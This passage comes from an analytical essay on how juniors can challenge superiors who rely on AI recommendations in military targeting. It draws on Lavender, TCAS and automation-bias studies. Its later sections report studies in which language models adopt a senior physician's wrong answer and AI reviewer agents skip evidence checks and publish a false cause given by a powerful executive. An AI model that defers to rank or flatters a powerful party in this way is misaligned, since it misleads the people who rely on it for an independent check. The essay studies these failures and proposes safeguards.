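AI-supported targeting is closer to the watch officer's work than any of these accidents are, but the evidence about it is much weaker. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

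According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. About two weeks into the war, the army approved the general use of its lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct. Officers then no longer had to examine why the system had chosen a person or the underlying intelligence. One said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and described himself as a stamp of approval.

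The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It said that its information systems were tools for analysts and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. The two accounts contradict each other on what analysts had to check.

If the officers' account is accurate, their superiors had endorsed a system, not particular names. An analyst could not use that approval to judge whether a particular man on the list was a militant, because it covered correct and incorrect names alike. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. An analyst who questioned a name would have had to find time to look for evidence that the procedure did not require. The officers describe haste and permission more clearly than fear of a superior, so their testimony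 is weak evidence of deference to rank.

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported a case in which someone caught an error. An anonymous Israeli intelligence officer said that a system had wrongly flagged school students listed in a spreadsheet as potential militants. The spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, was an exam list. He recognised the mistake by looking at the document, which a reviewer with 20 seconds might not have opened. The military told the agency that analysts examine targets independently, together with high-ranking officers. That arrangement is a useful check, but a weak one if the senior officer sees only the analyst's summary and not the source material.

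American policy also allows approval in advance. A 2012 directive, which the National Academies quote, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can consist of deciding beforehand how, when and where to use a weapon. A junior who later doubts a particular target may therefore be told that a human has already made the judgement.

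### When an officer only suspects a mistake

The duty to refuse an unlawful order offers such a junior little help. The US military's Manual for Courts-Martial allows a subordinate to be punished for disobeying an order that appears lawful, but not for disobeying a patently illegal one, such as an order to commit a crime. Similarly, under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who commits a war crime under orders may have a defence only if he was legally bound to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

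Unlike an order to shoot prisoners, an order to attack a hostile missile boat is not clearly unlawful. The watch officer's objection is that the vessel may be something else. An officer who knew that it was a trawler would be justified in refusing to help attack it, but this officer thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that it is one. Agreement between the software and the colonel makes certainty harder to reach, so the duty to refuse is weakest when a mistaken recommendation looks best supported.

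A more useful rule comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The colonel is therefore responsible for verifying the target, and needs to hear about the vessel's slow movement to do so. The officer can ask, "What have we done to confirm that this isn't a trawler?" without accusing anyone of a crime.

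Asking that question also disobeys no order. Military law mainly restricts the last step of graded assertiveness, in which a first officer would take the controls. A watch officer cannot take an equivalent step unless the headquarters has given the post authority to pause an attack. The earlier steps are lawful, though a colonel can still punish an officer informally for taking them, through appraisals and assignments.

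Whether a pause is safe depends on the target. A vessel that has moved slowly back and forth for an hour will probably still be there in 20 minutes, when a drone or patrol aircraft could look at it. Likewise, "knock it off" works in training because stopping does little harm. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery believed that they were about to come under attack, so a rule to stop whenever someone had a doubt could have left them defenceless against a real missile. A staff planning an attack in advance can safely follow such a rule more often than a crew defending itself can.

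### Experiments with AI advice on security decisions

Researchers have tested AI advice on military tasks, but mostly with civilians or by asking officers for their opinions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants first answered alone and could then change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

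People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introduction to AI might leave staff more trusting than none at all. However, the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training them, so other differences could explain the pattern. The participants were members of the public at a screen, with no commander and no consequences for a wrong answer.

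Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at American war colleges about hypothetical military uses of AI. His participants had the right background, but he measured what they said they would trust or support. As with the radiologists' ratings in the chest X-ray study, officers' stated trust may poorly predict what they do with a wrong label.

Neither experiment varied whether a commander had endorsed the AI's advice. They can help show who follows a machine recommendation, but not whether an officer would find the same recommendation harder to question after a colonel had approved it.

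## Can a machine help the junior to object?

A machine can help a junior to object if its warning comes from evidence that the senior's rank cannot affect, and if a rule already settles what to do when the warning contradicts the senior. Aircraft collision warnings now meet both conditions. AI systems that read what people write are less dependable, because in two 2026 studies several of them deferred to rank much as junior staff do. Nobody appears to have tested whether real subordinates speak up more when a machine contradicts their superior, so applying these findings to a headquarters is an inference.

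### Alarms that contradict the captain

The captain at Lubbock overrode both the stall warnings and a ground-proximity alarm. The alarms supported the first officer's wish to go around, but she still asked only once.

In the collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, a junior crew member repeated the machine's warning. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying 60 passengers and a DHL cargo Boeing were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. Both had a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. When a collision is about 35 seconds away, it issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other gets one to descend.

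The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the last minute before the collision. A Swiss controller, alone on duty and moving between two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS issued a command to climb to the Tupolev and a command to descend to the Boeing. A copilot in a rear seat of the Tupolev, who had no assigned duties on that flight, said, "It says 'climb'." One of the senior pilots in front replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" About half a minute after his first warning, he said again, "It says 'climb'." Five seconds later the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

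The Tupolev's copilot had read out the right instruction twice, but the plane's manual described obeying the controller as the most important way to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, as their own manual required. The German investigators concluded that each crew had followed its procedures, and that the difference between those procedures led to the collision. The Tupolev's senior pilots were themselves deferring to a controller who did not know that TCAS had told them to climb.

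The danger was known before the collision. Law (2002), in *ACAS Bulletin*, had compiled earlier incidents for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. His first example was a controller's instruction that contradicted an advisory, and he urged all crews to follow advisories. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes the same pattern in a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, which injured passengers and crew.

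### What a rule fixed in advance does

The FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* had already written into the regulations that American pilots could depart from a controller's clearance to follow TCAS. But permission leaves the captain with a choice, and a junior who disagrees with that choice has to argue.

After the Überlingen collision, the wording on resolution advisories (RAs) became mandatory. In August 2002 ICAO asked governments to make sure that crews followed RAs and never manoeuvred against them, even if a controller told them to. IATA, the airlines' trade association, states in its guidance that a crew "shall follow the RA" when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The FAA's *Responding to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA)* extends the instruction to cases where what the pilots see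 outside seems to contradict the system.

Under the Tupolev's manual, the copilot would have had to persuade his seniors that the machine was right and the controller wrong, at night and in about half a minute. Under the new rule, "It says 'climb'" is a complete argument, because everyone in the cockpit knows the crew must obey the advisory. Now a captain who keeps descending has to justify it. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility" for the outcome.

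The case for obeying TCAS is that it coordinates the direction of its advisory with the other aircraft, whose crew the captain can't consult in time. Even a sensible decision to descend is dangerous if the other crew has been told to descend too. By the time an advisory sounds, the ordinary means of keeping aircraft apart have already failed, and there is no time to find out why.

A rule to obey the machine also silences a junior who thinks the machine is wrong. Patriot crews had learned something close to such a rule, and it made it harder for them to doubt a false label. The rule therefore suits a system that rarely gives dangerous instructions, in an emergency too short for checking. If there is disagreement about a vessel that will still be there in 20 minutes, it would make more sense to require someone to look again.

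A rule about alarms, like the go-around rule, helps a junior only if crews expect to follow it. The Lubbock and Überlingen accidents don't show how often juniors speak up when they have both an alarm and a rule that captains respect.

### An AI that argues against the seniors

Alarms cover only dangers that designers anticipated and can measure. A language model can join a discussion of almost anything, so it might support a junior where no alarm exists. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior".

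The researchers assigned the roles at random and told the juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. In a text chat that labelled each message as coming from a senior, the junior or the AI, the groups discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. Separate briefings led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior a bold one. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In 12 groups the AI, which ran on GPT-4o, posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages, usually as gentle questions. In the other 12 it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about these private messages.

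The juniors rated each discussion on scales from 1 to 7:

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI made its own arguments | AI also relayed the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments, though they did not feel safer. One said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group." Similarly, Asch's students resisted the majority better when one other person disagreed with it.

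The researchers designed the relay to protect juniors, but it made them feel less safe. Some seniors ignored the AI's messages because an AI had written them. This did not harm the junior when the AI had come up with the argument, but when the argument was the junior's own, the junior watched the group dismiss it and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs.

Juniors also worried about authorship and responsibility. One complained that the AI had conveyed the idea "too formally". Another asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. Others found it hard to make a point at the right moment when they had to wait for the AI's next turn. A watch officer would have similar reasons to hesitate, since the colonel can easily dismiss a doubt that arrives as a remark by the software, and nobody can question the officer about the hour of movement that prompted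 it.

Lee and colleagues report that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as before. They typed more characters, but that increase was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Neither version noticeably changed how often the seniors got their way. Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 per cent of the time. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether an AI would help a junior who has spotted a real mistake. With only 12 juniors using each version, the averages are also imprecise. More fundamentally, this AI, unlike TCAS, had no evidence of its own. It disagreed because the researchers had set it up to, so the seniors had little reason to reconsider.

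### Clinical models and the senior physician

An AI that assesses the facts for itself might be harder to dismiss, as long as it does not change its assessment to suit the senior. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three language models would do this, using 308 multiple-choice medical cases. The researchers added one sentence to each case saying that a physician had chosen a particular option. They kept the case and the option the same and changed only the physician's rank.

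The table shows how often each model adopted the physician's answer when that answer was wrong.

| Described as | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Resident | 6.9% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Attending physician | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Domain specialist | 16.7% | 9.9% | 14.9% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, shows almost the same jump for a specialist. The effect was much smaller in Qwen.

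Some of these matches are coincidence. Without any physician's opinion, GPT-4o answered 28.6 per cent of the cases wrongly. Each case had four wrong options, so it would have chosen any given one about 7 per cent of the time. The medical student's wrong answer therefore had no visible effect on that rate, while the specialist's more than doubled it.

Giving a specialist more weight is not foolish in itself. When the specialist was right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 10.1 points, to 81.5 per cent. But a junior who consults the model wants an independent check on the senior, and deference weakens that check even when it improves average accuracy. The likelihood ratio used earlier for the colonel's approval shows by how much. It divides the chance that the model agrees with a specialist who is right by the chance that it agrees with one who is wrong:

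*71.4 ÷ 7.15 = 10* if the model has not seen the specialist's answer

*81.5 ÷ 16.7 = 4.9* if it has

So the model's agreement is worth about half as much when its input includes the specialist's choice. The model also contradicts a mistaken specialist less often, in 83 per cent of cases instead of 93. Both ratios are probably too high for real specialists, whose mistakes tend to be tempting ones that a model might also make. The software here partly copies the senior, whereas the colonel in the earlier example copied the software, but the junior can't tell the two situations apart.

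Reasons changed GPT-4o's answers far more than rank did. In a separate test, the model first answered correctly, then read a message insisting on a wrong answer. It switched to the wrong answer 1.2 per cent of the time when the message included neither rank nor reasons, 3.8 per cent when it included rank alone, 31.2 per cent when it included a plausible but fabricated argument, and 38.7 per cent when it included both. A medical student who gave valid reasons corrected 58 per cent of the model's errors, compared with 36 per cent for a specialist who gave none. A junior can therefore change such a model's answer by supplying facts, but a senior who argues persuasively for a wrong answer can change it too.

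GPT-4o also changed its answer more often when more physicians disagreed, abandoning 1.4 per cent of its correct answers when one physician simply disagreed and named a wrong answer, and 22 per cent when three did. When the message also included a statement that the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer, the figure for three physicians fell to 0.7 per cent. This resembles the effect of the TCAS rule, but GPT-4o could not check the guideline, so a false claim would presumably have worked just as well.

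Rank made little difference in one test. When the researchers repeated the same objection for ten rounds, GPT-4o changed its answer at some point in 8.3 per cent of cases when the objection came from a senior physician and 9.7 per cent when it came from an ordinary one.

### The same claim from a vice-president and an intern

The clinical models could not look anything up, but the AI reviewers in *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) could. These reviewers were AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, in a simulated company that had suffered a 47-minute outage. An internal change had caused the outage by cutting the available database connections from 200 to 20, but another AI agent wrongly blamed an outside supplier. Each reviewer could open up to two records before publishing an official cause.

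The study attributed the same wrong conclusion to four different reporters, including a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings. It tested ten models in four reviewer roles and ran each combination of model, role and reporter three times, for a total of 480 runs, or 120 for each reporter.

| Reporter | Reviewer opened relevant evidence | Reviewer published the false cause |
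|---|---|---|
| Vice-president with power over the reviewer | 94 of 120 | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Senior lawyer | 111 of 120 | 8 of 120 (7%) |
| Intern | 117 of 120 | 2 of 120 (2%) |
| Unlabelled agent | 116 of 120 | 5 of 120 (4%) |

The gap between the vice-president and the intern is far too large to be chance. Most of it comes from whether the reviewer checked. Reviewers who opened the relevant evidence published the false cause in 2 of 438 runs, while those who did not open it published the false cause in 37 of 42. Reviewers chose whether to check, so these figures do not prove that checking prevented the error, but the records did contain the answer.

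Reviewers also recorded a private assessment, and what they published contradicted it in only three of the 480 runs. People facing Asch-style pressure often say one thing aloud and write another. These agents deferred earlier, by investigating less, and then reached the wrong conclusion in private too. Asking such a system for a confidential second opinion would probably produce the same mistake.

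With the vice-president as reporter, four of the ten models never published the false cause, while one published it in 8 of its 12 runs. An organisation therefore cannot assume it knows whether its own system defers.

A follow-up of 48 runs varied the reporter's title and power separately. Reviewers named a wrong cause 25 percentage points more often when the reporter had power over them, whether the reporter was a vice-president or an engineer. The title alone made no such difference. The result could be chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers had picked two of the three models because those two had already proved susceptible. A title was enough in the clinical study, perhaps because "specialist" suggests knowledge of the case, whereas "vice-president" gives little reason to think that someone understands a database.

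The simulation also gave reviewers reasons not to check. Opening a restricted record took 20 of the 30 minutes before the deadline and, when the reporter was powerful, added to the reviewer's "career risk". Although the reviewers had no real careers, some of them checked less when *C* was higher, as the earlier inequality predicts for a person.

Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow to require an independent check of the evidence before the official record. In 20 new runs with one model, no reviewer published the false cause, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in ten. The change follows the same logic as the TCAS rule, because the party under pressure no longer decides whether to check.

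### When the machine flattens the gradient and when it inherits it

Whether a machine flattens the authority gradient depends first on what information it receives. TCAS works from signals between aircraft, which don't include who is captain or what the captain wants. A language model receives rank, opinions and threats in the same text as the evidence, so any of them can shift its answer. Software that labels a vessel a trawler from images alone, before the colonel has given a view, gives a doubtful watch officer independent evidence. An assistant that drafts its assessment after reading the colonel's approval may only restate the colonel's opinion. The officer would learn more by giving the assistant the vessel's track without mentioning the colonel's view.

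Independence is of little use if a junior can erase the disagreement, as happened when the Greeneville's technician changed the computer's estimate. Juniors do not have to decide whether to reveal a disagreement if the machine sounds a warning aloud or displays a label they cannot quietly edit.

Even then, the senior can say no, as the captains did at Lubbock and over Überlingen. The machine changes the balance of authority only if the organisation has already decided that seniors must respond when its output contradicts them, and if they normally do. Otherwise, the junior has better evidence but must still persuade the senior.

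## Which protocols carry over to AI, and what has to change?

Aviation's wording for raising a concern probably carries over to a senior who relies on AI, but the rules for what happens next need to change. A captain flying below the glide slope can usually give a reason, but a colonel who has accepted the software's label for a vessel may have no reason of his own. If he replies that the software is right 95 per cent of the time, he seems to have answered the concern even though he has not looked at the vessel. Most of the proposed changes therefore require someone to examine the evidence separately from the software. Researchers have tested some of these changes on people taking advice from an AI, but apparently never with a superior who had already endorsed that advice.

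### What each protocol takes for granted

The ratings in this table apply when the colonel relies on the software. "Plausible" means the protocol's conditions still seem to hold, and "doubtful" means at least one of them fails. No protocol is rated "tested", which would require measurements of people using the protocol to question AI advice.

| Protocol | What it needs | When the colonel relies on software | Verdict |
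|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Someone who can answer | He knows what he looked at, but perhaps not why the software chose the label | Plausible |
| Advocacy, assertion and the early steps of PACE | A fact both people can see | Both can open the vessel's track | Plausible |
| CUS | A senior who knows that the phrase calls for an explanation | He can reply with the software's accuracy rate | Doubtful |
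| Two-challenge rule | Time for a second attempt, and a clear sign that the first one failed | There is often time, but a confident reply can hide the fact that nobody checked | Doubtful as written |
| Taking control | A safe action the junior may take | The officer has none unless the headquarters grants one | Doubtful |
| "Go around" or "knock it off" | A safe way to stop | Delay is often safe when a staff plans an attack in advance | Plausible for planned attacks |
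| Verbalize, verify, monitor | A colleague who verifies independently | It works only if the colleague looks at more than the label | Plausible |

The officer should ask the colonel what he did, because the colonel can answer that. The officer can also use the answer to judge how strong the colonel's approval is as evidence. The colonel may misremember, as some pilots did in the automation experiments, so the officer should ask him to open the images again.

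The two-challenge rule needs a different trigger for escalation. *The AI Colleague* (Yuh, Cho and Lee, 2026) argues for extending the rule to AI in hospitals, so that staff question an algorithm's output as routinely as a senior colleague's plan, but does not test the proposal. In the version it cites, staff escalate a concern if nobody acknowledges it. Acknowledgement is a weak test. The captain of the Vincennes raised his hand to acknowledge the doubt about Flight 655, and nothing followed. The rule would work better if the officer escalated when nobody had *checked* the concern after two attempts.

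Shively and colleagues point out that airline crews already use "verbalize, verify, monitor" to manage automation, for example when they change the autopilot's mode. In the headquarters, the colonel could announce, "I'm approving track 12 as hostile," and the watch officer would verify the identification before it took effect. The verification adds nothing if the officer only reads the same label.

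Shively and colleagues also propose two additions to CRM for crews that work with automation. One is two-way communication, in which the software shows its reasons and its confidence, and the human can supply information it lacks. A pilot choosing an airport for a sick passenger, for example, may know something about the nearby hospitals that isn't in the software. The watch officer could likewise enter the hour of slow movement and see whether the label changed.

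The other addition is a "working agreement", which settles in advance who is responsible for what and under which conditions. In the paper's example, the automation may follow a route by itself until it detects a possible hazard, and must then ask the human whether to proceed. A headquarters could agree that software may label vessels but a person must open the track before anyone approves an attack.

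Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It treats the human as the leader and covers how the automation can get the leader's attention. It does not cover a junior whose leader already agrees with the automation, so using the paper to support the watch officer is an inference.

### Judge before seeing the label

The best-tested change is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigning 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. One group judged each case before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third worked without AI.

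The participants read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, based on the inference that this pupil was not engaged. Half of the recommendations each participant saw contained this kind of error.

| | Own judgement first | AI recommendation first |
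|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the AI's wrong answer in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who judged first did about as well as those who had no AI, while those who saw the recommendation first did worse. When the AI was right, the small difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss. The participants were students choosing from fixed options, and a panel of experts decided which options were correct.

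An older experiment suggests that the loss can be real. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. Agreeing less often was a disadvantage because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Judging first took no longer overall.

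The radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. This could be a problem for a watch officer, whose doubt needs to reach someone else. A headquarters should therefore not let the officer decide whether a disagreement needs a second look. Software could compare the officer's recorded judgement with the label and alert another analyst whenever they differ.

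An unsure officer may also abandon a written judgement when the AI disagrees. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 participants had first given an answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The analysis was exploratory and cannot show that confidence caused people to keep their own answers. Still, it would be sensible for the officer to write down the observation as well as the conclusion, because "back and forth at three knots for an hour" remains true even if the officer loses confidence that the vessel is a trawler.

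Having the officer judge before seeing the AI's advice has been tested as a defence against wrong advice, but it is only plausible as a defence against advice that a colonel has endorsed. To work there, the screen would have to hide the colonel's approval as well as the AI's label until the officer had recorded a judgement. The colonel should also judge first, because his approval adds little evidence if he usually copies the software.

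### Let the senior speak last and say what he checked

If the colonel gives his view first, he can change what his staff report, just as the Airbus captain's choices changed the student pilots' decisions. Hearing from juniors first would plausibly prevent some of this, but none of the studies of AI advice described here varied the order in which seniors and juniors spoke.

When the colonel speaks, he should say whether he checked the track and the images or only read the label. An officer can then tell whether the colonel's approval should outweigh the doubt.

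Some colonels will say "checked" out of habit or to avoid embarrassment. A display that records which files a colonel opened would make the claim easier to verify, although he could open an image without studying it. Yuh and colleagues recommend asking where an output came from, because generative AI writes in the same style as a colleague and a team may not realise that a report came from a machine and needs a different kind of checking. If the colonel's written assessment began as the software's draft, his staff should know that too.

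A captain who has one minute to respond to a possible missile does not have time to let everyone else speak first.

### Name a fact and a check

An officer who says "I don't trust the AI" invites an argument about its average accuracy, which the officer will probably lose because the software is usually right. A more useful challenge is, "The vessel has gone back and forth at three knots for an hour. Can we open the track?" The colonel can see the movement and open the track, whatever he thinks of the software. This advice is plausible because the wording resembles the ship's officer's question about the rudder, but nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of wording.

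A strict rule of this kind would silence an officer who senses a problem but cannot yet name it, which is the situation CUS was meant for. A possible solution is aviation's "golden rule" that pilots must always understand what the automation is doing. If they lose that understanding, they reduce the level of automation step by step, or switch it off, until they regain it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), which describes the rule, brings together doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department.

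Applying the golden rule at the headquarters would give CUS the fixed response it lacks. When an officer says, "I'm uncomfortable with this label," the staff would set the label aside and look at the images and the track, without the officer having to prove first that the software was wrong.

Ong and colleagues also note that automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them. If the headquarters' software had similar limits, the officer could object that the image was too old or the vessel too small for the label to be valid. They write that whether developers can build generative AI that keeps within such limits is still an open question. Both ideas are plausible but untested, since the article offers proposals without new data.

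Another way to provide a shared fact is to show how reliable each recommendation seems. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating shown as a number and a traffic light. This was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

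Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the nudge's true benefit could be very small. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The main score also combined cases where the advice was sound with cases where it was flawed.

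A red light could help the watch officer object, because the colonel can see it too and it isn't just the officer's opinion. But a green light could make objecting harder. If the models that supply the rating misread the same blurred image, the light would be green even though the software and the colonel were wrong, and the officer would have to argue against all three. The trial did not examine how a traffic light affects a junior who disagrees with a superior.

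### Send the concern to someone who has not seen the answer

The officer could send the evidence to someone who has seen neither the label nor the approval, instead of asking the colonel to reconsider. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar arrangement that involves no difference in rank. A person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie.

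If all three make their mistakes independently, the chance of a correct result is

*p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p*

where *p* is each person's accuracy and *a* is the AI's. The first term covers cases in which the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If people are right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, the result is right 93 per cent of the time, and 26 per cent of cases need a tiebreaker.

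Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They paired judgements that people had made without AI, so nobody worked under this arrangement. The method was more accurate in every dataset than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

The average hides a weakness that matters greatly for the trawler:

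| When the person and the AI disagreed | Tiebreaker who had not seen the AI's answer | Person who received the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose the AI's answer | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 47% | 80% |

The method did better overall because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker sided with it more than half the time. If the tiebreaker's mistakes had been independent of the AI's, the tiebreaker would have rejected the AI's wrong answers as often as people usually get such cases right. Cases that mislead an AI probably tend to mislead people too.

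Independent tiebreaking has therefore been tested as a way to improve average accuracy, but it is doubtful as the final safeguard before an attack. A majority vote treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but attacking a trawler is far worse than waiting 20 minutes to identify a missile boat. A safer rule would be to hold the attack if any of the three disagreed, until new evidence settled the matter. The second analyst should also receive the vessel's track, because an analyst who sees only the image may repeat the software's mistake.

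The tiebreaking analyst's accuracy also matters. With a highly accurate tiebreaker, the method beat ordinary AI advice by about 6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. It did slightly worse than ordinary advice when the tiebreaker was poor. Berger and colleagues suggest saving scarce experts for this role. In a headquarters, the tiebreaker could be an experienced analyst in another room who does not work for the colonel.

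### From first doubt to pause

The following script combines these changes. It assumes that the vessel is not threatening anyone and that a standing order lets the watch officer put a planned attack on hold without disobeying anyone. The times are estimates.

| Time (min:sec) | What happens | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The officer records a judgement before the screen reveals the label or the approval | "Probably a trawler. Back and forth at three knots for an hour." |
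| 0:30 | The screen shows a hostile missile boat, approved by the colonel, and the officer raises the doubt with him | "Sir, this vessel has gone back and forth at three knots for an hour, as a trawler would. Did you check the track or read the label?" |
| 0:50 | The colonel states what he checked | "I read the label. That software is hardly ever wrong." |
| 1:00 | The officer asks for a particular check | "Can we open the track before the attack goes ahead?" |
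| 1:10 | The colonel refuses | "No. The identification stands." |
| 1:20 | The officer calls the hold | "I've asked twice and nobody has checked the track. Hold on this target." |
| 1:30 | The colonel confirms it, as the standing order requires | "Holding." |
| 2:00 | The officer sends the track and images, without the label, to an analyst in another room | "What kind of vessel is this?" |
| 7:30 | The analyst replies | "A trawler, I think, but I'd want a closer look." |
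| 8:00 | The colonel orders new evidence | "Keep the hold and send a drone." |

The attack is on hold within a minute and a half. The analyst takes most of the remaining time, and the drone might need another 20 minutes. The officer never claims that the software is unreliable or that the colonel was careless. The colonel answers the officer twice, and under the usual two-challenge rule those replies might have ended the matter. They do not end it here because neither includes a check.

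The conversation would go differently if the colonel said, "I watched the track for ten minutes. It matches the patrol we saw on Tuesday." He would then have considered the officer's main evidence and given a reason the officer could check. The officer could drop the challenge, but the recorded disagreement should still go to the analyst before an attack. If the analyst answered "missile boat", the drone should still go, because tiebreakers often repeat an AI's mistake.

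If the vessel suddenly turned towards a friendly ship at high speed, the hold would no longer be safe. The movement would also be new evidence that the vessel was not a trawler. The standing order would have to specify that the hold then lapses and the ordinary rules for self-defence apply.

### Delay, false alarms and ritual

Most challenges to accurate software will be mistaken. Suppose that watch officers challenged 83 per cent of wrong labels and 29 per cent of correct ones, the rates at which physicians stopped unsafe and safe advice in the simulation by Festor and colleagues. Suppose also that the software was wrong in five of every 100 labels. They would challenge about four wrong labels and 28 correct ones, so the share of justified challenges would be

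*(0.83 × 5) ÷ (0.83 × 5 + 0.29 × 95) = 13%*

At eight minutes each, the 32 challenges would take more than four hours, or about an hour for every wrong label caught. The colonel would also learn that seven in eight challenges were mistaken, and might stop listening. Real officers would probably challenge less often than the physicians did, because the physicians were answering a researcher's question and did not have to contradict a superior.

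An hour's delay is easy to justify if it prevents an attack on a fishing boat, but harder to justify if it only corrects an entry in a shipping log. The obvious response is to limit the full procedure to actions that nobody can reverse, such as launching a weapon. If one label in 20 led to a planned attack, this limit would cut the delay per 100 labels from four hours to about 13 minutes, assuming the same rates.

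The headquarters would have to list those actions beforehand, or a colonel in a hurry could decide that an attack was not one of them. It should also mark contested labels as disputed even when no attack is planned. Otherwise a wrong label can spread to other screens and look established by the time someone proposes an attack, much as one operator's F-14 label did on the Vincennes.

If the procedure is limited, staff may use it too rarely to manage it under pressure. Ong and colleagues recommend simulations in which the AI fails, so that clinicians practise when to trust, question and override it. They note that the European Union requires airline pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* also calls for such training, and describes a hypothetical operation in which surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses disagree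 about a system's suggestion. A headquarters exercise should include a colonel who has already accepted the wrong label, because a superior's endorsement is what makes the challenge hard.

A procedure that people use every day can become a ritual in which the colonel says "checked", the officer asks the required question, and neither looks at the vessel. More required phrases would probably not help. In one of the automation experiments, adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation had no significant effect. An organisation could occasionally plant errors to test whether staff still look, provided that the exercise cannot lead to a real attack. Ong and colleagues also suggest monitoring how often people agree with the AI. If an officer's first judgements differ from the AI's label in one case in five, but the colonel has approved every label for six months, that would be a warning that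 the approvals mean little.

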